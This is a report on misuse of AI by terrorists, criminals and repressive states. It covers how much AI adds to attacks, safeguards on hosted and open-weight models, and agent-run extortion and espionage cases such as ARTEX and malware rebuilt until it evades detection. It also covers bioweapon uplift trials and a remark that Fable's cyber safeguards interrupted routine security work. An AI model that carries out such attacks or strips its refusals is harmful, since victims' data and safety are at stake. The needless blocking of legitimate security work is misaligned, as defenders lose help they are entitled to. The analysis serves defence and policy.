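# Misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and repressive governments, and why states differ in how much they fear it

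## Who might misuse AI, and what does AI add?

Misuse of AI means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Harm that AI agents cause without anyone asking them to is a separate problem, with different causes and remedies. Governments worry most about the use of AI to break into or sabotage computer networks, to spy, and to help with weapons, from drones and homemade bombs to biological agents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance for developers, treats misuse risk as the probability of a harm combined with its size.

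The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, reports strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations. It could not establish whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. Much of the argument over misuse is about whether AI has made a difference where it has been used.

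### The actors

A threat actor is a person, group or government unit that intends harm and tries to use AI for it. Lone individuals usually have the fewest resources, with little money, no training and nobody they can safely ask for help. Terrorist and insurgent groups have members, funds and sometimes territory. Terrorists use violence to frighten a wider public, while insurgents fight a government for control of land and people, and many organisations do both. Criminals mostly want money, so they care about how much an attack costs and how many they can carry out. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, gains from anything that lets it attack more firms per week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools to criminals.

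States use contractors, which are companies or freelancers they pay to break into networks or watch people, and proxies, which are armed groups they fund, train or equip to fight their enemies. Repressive governments want to watch, intimidate and silence their own citizens, at home and in exile. This report includes these governments because most do not make advanced models and have to get them from abroad, much as a criminal does.

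The line between state and non-state actors is hard to draw. States arm groups that they do not formally command. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the weapons that the Irish Republican Army got from Libya, and Iran's network of allied militias, which took four decades of training, equipment and money to build. Non-state groups can also learn skills from states. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. For the worst weapons, the two kinds of actor may be inseparable. According to a 2024 report by the US National Academies, cited in the same paper, a terrorist group would need a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself to carry out a nuclear attack. A hacker can also work for a ministry by day and extort companies on his own account by night,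 and the intrusions look the same to his victims.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial security dialogue. In one, Qi Haotian adds that models, data, cloud computing and skilled people move between companies, research groups and governments, and across borders. A rule that barred non-state actors from using a model would therefore miss many cases. For example, a contractor can open an account as an ordinary company, and a state that obtains a model lawfully can pass the results to a militia.

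### Motive, access and ability

An attacker needs a motive, access to the target and the necessary materials, and the ability (knowledge and skill) to carry out the attack. AI mainly affects ability.

Motive alone rules out many potential attackers. Kempkey and colleagues observe that armed groups that depend on a local population for recruits and money have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because it would turn that population against them. Lack of access to materials rules out others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to the difficulty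 of carrying out such attacks.

They take AI seriously all the same, because a conversation differs from a manual. A manual cannot answer a follow-up question, adapt its instructions to what the reader has to hand, or help work out why a step failed. A human mentor can do all this, but every talk with a mentor risks exposure to an informant or to surveillance. A chatbot offers adaptable advice to someone who tells no other person what he is planning. (On a commercial service the secrecy is weaker than it looks, since the company may be monitoring what users ask.)

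Brookings' *Democratizing harm* argues that AI-enabled drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns required a state's resources or backing only a few years earlier, but that cheap commercial AI has brought them within reach of terrorist, hacking and drug-trafficking groups. The evidence from actual terrorist plots is weaker. Kempkey and colleagues report that planners used AI in multiple attacks and plots in 2025, but find limited evidence that it improved the outcome. They also cite the analyst David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI gave terrorists something that would have been hard to get otherwise.

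### Uplift

Wells was in effect asking about uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with AI than with other available means, such as web search, books or hired experts. If a chatbot correctly answers a dangerous question but a web search finds the same answer just as fast, the chatbot provides no uplift, however bad the transcript looks. But a model that only repeats published facts can provide uplift if it gathers and explains in an hour what would have taken a novice a month to piece together.

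The direct way to measure what AI adds is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model, and set both groups the same task. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 30 of 100 succeed with the model as well. The uplift is the difference, ten percentage points, so researchers need both groups to measure it. Because a real attempt at a weapon could break treaties and national law, they often substitute a similar but harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

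*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can go wrong in these trials. Members of the comparison group may secretly use a model, the company may update the model halfway through, or the volunteers may differ too much from the people the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Organisations also use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. RAND, a US research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has applied it to help for people who want to do real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to another. A figure for uplift is of little use unless readers know who received the help and what they would have had instead.

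Estimates of how much AI adds to misuse can depend heavily on the baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose danger threshold is "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and faults the developer for never specifying how much is material. Under that wording, last year's models arguably count among the tools already available. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise tells developers to compare a new model with existing ones, and calls the difference marginal risk. This is sensible for a decision about a single release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add a small, acceptable risk and still build up a large total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids that problem by using a baseline of attackers who use little or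 no AI, though fewer real attackers fit that description every year.

What AI adds also depends on the actor's existing skill, as Qi points out in the Brookings essays. A trained chemist has little to learn from an AI tutor but may save time through automation, while a novice may need the tutor first. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices to do things they otherwise couldn't.

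### Hosted models, open-weight models and safeguards

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets users send requests over the internet, while anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways to release a model from least to most open. A company can keep a model private, let outside programmers call it from their own software, let customers retrain a version for their own needs, publish the weights (as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1), or publish the training data and code as well.

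Safeguards make a model refuse harmful requests, or detect and block those requests. Developers can build them into the model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to decline. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers, and staff who review suspicious activity and shut accounts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends both approaches but says safeguards are often brittle.

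A hosted model can have screening programs, account checks and built-in refusals, and its producer can fix a weakness for every user at once. Once the weights are public, people can run the model on their own machines without the screening or account checks, and a motivated user can remove the refusals too. The producer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risk as spreading internationally and irreversibly, and therefore treats managing it as a shared interest among countries.

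Open weights have advantages beyond commercial ones. Independent researchers can examine the model, people in poorer regions can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users with sensitive data can keep that data on their own computers. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap persists, offering a capability only through a hosted service delays its arrival in open models by months, perhaps a year.

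Dual-use knowledge and tools, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends, also complicate safeguards. A program that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them and helps an intruder break in. If a model refuses every question about such flaws, it withholds help from defenders as well as attackers, and the attackers can switch to an open-weight model.

### The 2018 warning

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first full statement of the worry that AI could be misused. Earlier work had analysed particular scenarios, such as the subversion of military autonomous weapons, but this paper treated digital, physical and political security together. It had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It described AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and expressed doubt that researchers could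 simply avoid making things that others might use to cause harm.

Their argument starts from some properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and with more computing power or more copies, it can do the task many more times. Software also spreads easily. They concluded that existing threats would expand: more people would be able to carry out a given attack, more often, against targets that had not been worth the trouble before. Their main example was spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for one victim. It works better than mass-mailed fraud but takes skilled labour each time, so attackers had to trade quality against quantity. Automating the research and writing eases that trade-off.

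They also expected new threats. Some would use abilities that people lack, such as convincingly imitating someone else's voice or steering every drone in a swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in AI systems that the victims had adopted, for example by altering a few pixels so that a self-driving car misreads a stop sign. They expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. They thought AI could affect motive as well, because an attacker who can act anonymously and never has to see the victim may be more willing to attack.

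Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that was plausible within five years, and their forecast applied only if adequate defences were lacking. More than eight years later, their claim about expansion has held up best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, in cyber operations, AI has so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods and has not created new kinds of attack. However, fraudsters use deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a person) to get past identity checks, which one could count as either a new threat or ordinary impersonation with better tools. The claim that attacks are becoming harder to trace is difficult to test, because the cases that would confirm it are the ones investigators understand least.

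### Attempts, success and severity

The word "expansion" covers several changes that are worth separating. For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a decomposition that is standard in risk assessment:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}$$

The attempt rate is how often actors try, the success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the damage if it does. Expected harm is the product of the three, so moderate increases in more than one of them compound. With ten attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and 50 deaths per successful attack (invented figures), the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If AI raised attempts by half and doubled the success rate, the expected toll would triple to 150, even with no change in the number of deaths per successful attack.

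The number of attackers and their success rate can also move in opposite directions. Suppose ten skilled attackers each have a one-in-five chance of success, and AI then draws in thirty novices who each have a one-in-fifty chance. The overall success rate falls from 20 to 6.5 per cent, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from 2 to 2.6. An analyst who tracked only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

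*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides uplift along similar lines for computer crime. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks an actor can launch. Efficacy uplift is the increase in the chance that an attack works, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. Target uplift corresponds only roughly to severity, because better-defended victims are also harder to attack successfully.

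Kempkey and colleagues judge it a "realistic possibility" that AI help with planning terrorist attacks will raise the attempt rate and the success rate in the near term. They think a rise in severity is unlikely, because attackers would still have to acquire materials and get a device past guards. With capable AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, they judge that attempts and successes are likely to rise and that greater severity is a realistic possibility. These phrases come from a British intelligence scale and express confidence that an increase will happen, without estimating its size. The judgements also assume that armed groups obtain sufficiently capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast when they will.

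## How much does AI help with hacking, spying and sabotage?

The skills people need to break into computer systems depend on why they are doing it. Spies steal information and have to stay hidden from its owner, sometimes for months. Extortionists, who steal or lock data and demand money for it, have to reveal themselves eventually, so they can be clumsy as long as they are fast. Saboteurs want to disrupt or destroy something. If the target is a pump or a generator, they have to know which command will do damage as well as how to break into the network.

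Companies and governments have published many cases of AI-assisted extortion and espionage. The record on sabotage is much thinner.

In June 2024 American officials described modest benefits to hackers from AI. FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, then deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division: "A beginner hacker can go to the intermediate level". She said that AI helped with simple scripts, coding errors and fraudulent messages, and the officials thought it still gave defenders a clear advantage. Attackers at that time mostly typed questions and used the answers themselves. Newer AI agents run commands and use the results to choose what to try next, so attackers can give them work that a person used to do by hand.

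### Extortion and espionage since 2025

In mid-2025 one criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, to extort organisations in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, counted "potentially" at least 17 victims in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' files. Claude helped him find weak points, collect passwords and sort the stolen data, and read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay. His demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a criminal team, but it did not say how much the victims paid.

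In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had run an espionage campaign that September. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI. Human operators reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the removal of data, whereas in the earlier extortion case a person directed the operation. According to the same briefing, some researchers doubt whether the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported. Autonomy and success are separate questions, since an agent can work alone for hours and achieve little.

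Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts (about 560) used AI to write malware, while only 6.5 per cent (about 54) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Attackers can write malware in advance, but moving through a live network means reacting to whatever is there, so the gap suggests that most of these users still wanted AI for preparation. The figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and Mishcon de Reya points out that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, the study understates what the most skilled attackers do with AI.

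Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The most elaborate was run by GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic links to a Russian state hacking group known to security companies as Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and makers of drone parts. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

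GTG-20006 used AI at every stage of its work. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Normally, once defenders can recognise a piece of malware, the spies have to spend time and money on a new one. Anthropic argues that automatic rebuilding shifts this burden back to the defender, "at least in theory".

The same report describes several criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them breached a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full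 control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic's explanation for why this matters is economic. In simplified form, a criminal's expected profit from an attack is

$$\text{expected profit} = p \times R - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the victim pays, $R$ is the payment and $c$ is the cost of the attack. Take a small firm that would pay $20,000, with a 5 per cent chance of success (invented figures). The attack brings in $1,000 on average. If it takes $3,000 worth of skilled labour, nobody bothers. If an agent does it for $200, the criminal makes $800, even though the attack is no more likely to work and the victim is no richer. Cheap labour therefore exposes firms that were previously too small to attack.

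Criminals also cut $c$ by stealing access to AI. Paying customers reach hosted models with digital keys, and attackers who find a key can use the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw such thefts cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day.

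### Has AI closed the gap between states and lone operators?

Anthropic goes further in the September report and claims that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its best example is the hacktivist, who worked alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and suppliers in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up people connected with the targeted political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data.

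In a second example, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen candidates in a month. This is weaker evidence that AI helps beginners than the students' age suggests, because one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

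Anthropic is describing its own product, and it sees only its own users. It has a commercial interest in presenting Claude as powerful and its investigators as effective, but also in not looking like a supplier to criminals. It says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It has no comparison group, so its claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement of how much AI helped, not a measurement.

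Evidence from other companies supports part of the claim. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an intrusion, investigated by Mandiant, in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a Chinese-speaking operator gave an agent one instruction and left it to pick new targets. The agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so Anthropic could not have seen the operation. Researchers could study it only because the agent accidentally put its own files on the open internet. Careful attackers leave fewer records, so published cases probably over-represent careless attackers.

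*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' use of AI by Cisco's security research group, Talos, found that how much attackers could do with AI depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices produced malicious tools with limited capabilities and limited success, while advanced users built far more sophisticated ones. If AI helps experts at least as much as beginners, beginners can reach last year's professional standard and still be behind the professionals.

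Anthropic's own cases suggest that lone operators can now attack as many organisations as a team once could, but do not show that they can get into a particular well-defended organisation. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mostly took what they found exposed. GTG-20006 targeted specific officials and drone makers, and compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach some of them. A Russian-speaking criminal group in the same report sought access to an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

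Laboratory tests can separate the model's ability from the operator's. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) runs models through a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Long attacks are difficult because errors accumulate. If a model got each step right 95 per cent of the time, with no second attempts, it would finish all 32 steps in only 19 per cent of runs ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). At 99 per cent per step, it would finish in 72 per cent of runs. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. But the simulated network has no active defenders to notice the intruder, cut off a machine or change a password. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but is weak evidence of how it would fare against a security team that responds.

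### More automation in autumn 2026

Help Net Security reports that, as of September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. In November they reported one. Kumari describes the system, called exploit_agent, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Google found it on an exposed server. The system watched for security updates to popular software, worked out which flaw each update repaired, wrote a program to exploit the flaw and ran it, without human involvement. According to NTN24, the server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

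AI found and exploited the flaw without a person, but someone built the system, paid for or stole access to the models, and had a use for the data. enikos.gr's *Google* (2026) reports that Google put the threat at stage five of its own scale, where AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

The FBI's warning that month concerned ARTEX, a program that a Chinese developer had released in July for authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program passes it to AI agents that run on an outside model of the user's choice. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers with little technical expertise can use it to run complex operations against several targets at once, and in some intrusions they gained privileged access in under three hours. In South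 Korea, attackers used it against financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

Some of the figures need careful reading. The FBI's alert says that an attack on customers of Cloud Backup, a service from the software company ConnectWise, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. Four days later, according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the bureau described "attempted authentication" against those organisations, which means attackers tried to log in. The alert also cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, but not every owner is a criminal. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports an earlier count of 1,465 machines, of which 155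 also ran software common in attacks.

Even the agents' own records can be unreliable. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded what appeared to be ARTEX agents at work, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that the successes the agents claimed elsewhere remain unverified.

ARTEX supports one part of Anthropic's argument, that states and criminals increasingly use the same tools. Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attack on a group aligned with the Chinese state, while the security company CrowdStrike attributed the South Korean thefts to someone who wanted money.

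### Sabotage

The FBI lists energy and manufacturing among the sectors that attackers have targeted with ARTEX, but this does not mean that AI has run attacks on power stations and factories. An attacker who breaks into an energy company's office network would still have much more to do to stop its turbines. The two campaigns the bureau singles out led to stolen personal data and an attack on a backup service's customers, and the system Google found targeted websites.

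The attacks described in a US government advisory from August 2026 come closer to sabotage. According to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, attackers were using AI-written scripts against a Siemens line of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and monitor processes in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies called this an "active threat". OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists equipment damage among the risks but describes no actual damage. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk, it is an active threat* quotes a security researcher who suspected that the attackers were affiliated with Iran, which would make this a state operation or close to one.

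The largest recent case of physical sabotage was in France, where hackers turned up the temperature of commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, on the night of 11 October 2026. At least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, and losses may have reached tens of millions of euros. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cybersecurity agency called "moderate effects". France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

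There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model", but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence. The attack may not have needed AI. Security experts thought it looked easy, and the company behind many of the refrigerators said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software. AI can hardly raise the chance of success against targets this weak, though it could help the attacker find and reach more sites.

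Non-state groups have also caused physical damage. In December 2025 US agencies described pro-Russian hacktivists who had broken into poorly protected control devices at water, food and energy facilities. Some of these attacks caused such damage, according to the Virginia Department of Health's notice *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which does not mention AI. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who did use AI, breached an energy company and then claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic, which reports the claim, does not say that they tried it.

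As of November 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a non-state actor using AI to cause physical damage. This is limited reassurance, because investigators can't tell from a burnt-out refrigerator whether a person or a model wrote the command. They usually learn about AI use from the model's provider or from an attacker's exposed server. It is also not always clear who counts as a non-state actor. The French authorities said that the Iranian unit worked through front groups that posed as independent hacktivists.

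### Attack and defence

AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders as well as intruders. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. According to FedScoop, the US government imposed export controls on the model in June 2026 and lifted them after a review of its safeguards. An FBI official said that Mythos had also found flaws in open-source code that many other programs rely on. If the maintainers fix those flaws before intruders exploit them, everyone who installs the fix is safer.

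Defenders have been building AI tools too. In August 2025 several companies and research teams released free programs that find and repair software flaws automatically, according to Axios. A Microsoft prototype for spotting malware caught only 24 per cent of malicious files at the time. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026) describes a later Google product that combines the company's Gemini models with CodeMender, which repairs software automatically. The FBI plans to use AI to analyse malware and to decide which victims to warn first, according to CyberScoop.

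A software patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. According to NTN24, Google found that AI is especially effective against flaws that already have a patch, because the attacker has much less material to search. Attacks on zero-days, flaws with no patch yet, rose more slowly for most of the period, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August.

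Faster attacks proportionally increase exposure most for companies that install security updates promptly. Suppose attackers used to need five days to turn a published fix into a working attack and now need one. A company that installs updates after seven days was exposed for two days and is now exposed for six. A company that takes sixty days was already an easy target, and its exposure rises from fifty-five days to fifty-nine. To get back to two days of exposure, the faster company would have to install updates within three days, which is difficult if it must first check that they won't break anything.

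The new attack tools leave traces that defenders can recognise. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes Google's judgement that they "trade stealth for velocity", although Google expects this to change as the models improve. According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and security software blocked some attempts to reach the servers controlling a victim's network. For now, these tools suit crime better than long-term espionage, because detection matters less to an extortionist who finishes in three hours than to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

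AI also creates extra work for defenders. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, repaired two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online, probably written by AI, and security staff had to check which ones worked. Mishcon de Reya also found in its own testing that the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model interrupted routine security work. A bank can pay people to deal with both problems, but a butcher with an internet-connected refrigerator probably has no security staff. A repair written by AI won't help him until someone installs it.

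## Does AI bring biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups?

Biological weapons use living organisms or the toxins they produce to cause disease, and chemical weapons are manufactured poisons. Anyone who wants either kind has to make and handle a physical substance. AI can give advice about that work, but someone still has to do it, and a mistake can kill them. A hacker, by contrast, can retry a failed attack within minutes. Some diseases also spread from person to person, so a biological attack could harm people in countries the attacker never targeted.

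### Why most attempts have failed

A group that wants such a weapon has to obtain the materials, carry out delicate laboratory work, produce enough of the substance without ruining it, and deliver it to the victims. It has to get past all four obstacles, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{materials}) \times P(\text{laboratory work}) \times P(\text{production}) \times P(\text{delivery})$$

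Each term is the chance that a group gets past one obstacle, given that it has got past the earlier ones. If the four chances were 50, 20, 20 and 25 per cent (invented figures), one attempt in 200 would succeed. If AI raised the chance of success in the laboratory work from 20 to 100 per cent, the overall chance would rise fivefold, but only to one in 40. An alarmed analyst who stressed the fivefold rise and a sceptic who stressed the 39 failures in every 40 attempts would both be right.

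AI helps most when a group lacks knowledge. The group can learn from a model what it would need, but a supplier can still refuse to sell it. The US government recently imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a list of stories in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. But materials are easier to get than they used to be. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that customers can buy synthetic DNA and contract out parts of the laboratory work.

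Laboratory skill is partly tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A group cannot safely rehearse production or delivery, which depend on equipment, quantities and conditions on the day.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more advantages than almost any other non-state group. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and enough money to build its own laboratories and a chemical plant. Its members tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but there is no evidence that they killed anyone that way. In one attempt they released a vaccine strain that could not cause the disease. Their chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The toll might have been far higher, but the poison was impure and their way of releasing it was crude.

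Aum's record shows that money and science degrees are not enough to make a biological weapon, but also that a determined group could carry out a deadly chemical attack decades before chatbots existed. An AI adviser might have told the cult that its vaccine strain was useless, but the cult would still have had to purify the poison itself.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were sent by a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the training and access to the bacterium. Some scientists disputed the evidence, but if the bureau was right, he had a rare combination of skill, access and the wish to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a research group on such risks, on why this combination is rare: "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do seldom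 have deep biological expertise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will make this overlap more common. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he argues that AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if it became easy.

### Can AI teach the hands-on part?

Sceptics doubt that a lack of advice is what stops small groups from making these weapons. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, argues that delicate experiments often fail, and that a textbook alone cannot teach a researcher to work out what went wrong and fix it. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that the alarming answers their chatbots gave to expert testers reflect public information and do not enable real-world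 harm.

Some claims on the other side go too far. In early 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought to the White House a container of easily available ingredients chosen on Claude's advice about how to cause a pandemic. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, says this confirms that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. But a box of ingredients gets someone past only part of the first obstacle. Hiebert also quotes a think-tank report that found non-state groups had tried biological attacks "with limited success" because such weapons are so complex to build and use.

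The better reply to the sceptics is that AI can help troubleshoot failed experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a test of 322 hard questions about such problems in virology. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of it, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. A model may also provide information that a beginner would miss. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the New York Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

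However, novices who took SecureBio's test with AI help scored only 28 per cent. They beat the experts but scored less than half what the best models did alone. Apparently the novices asked poor questions, or could not tell good answers from bad ones. In a laboratory, they would also face the difficulty of carrying out the advice by hand.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, four in five of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

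Participants worked alone, using harmless substitutes, on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their usual screening programs. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

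Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when so few participants succeed, one or two lucky ones can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8 per cent and put it ahead.

More people completed each individual task, so those comparisons are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five. Its clearest advantage was on the core task that most people managed, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could occur by chance. The AI group also had a higher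 success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

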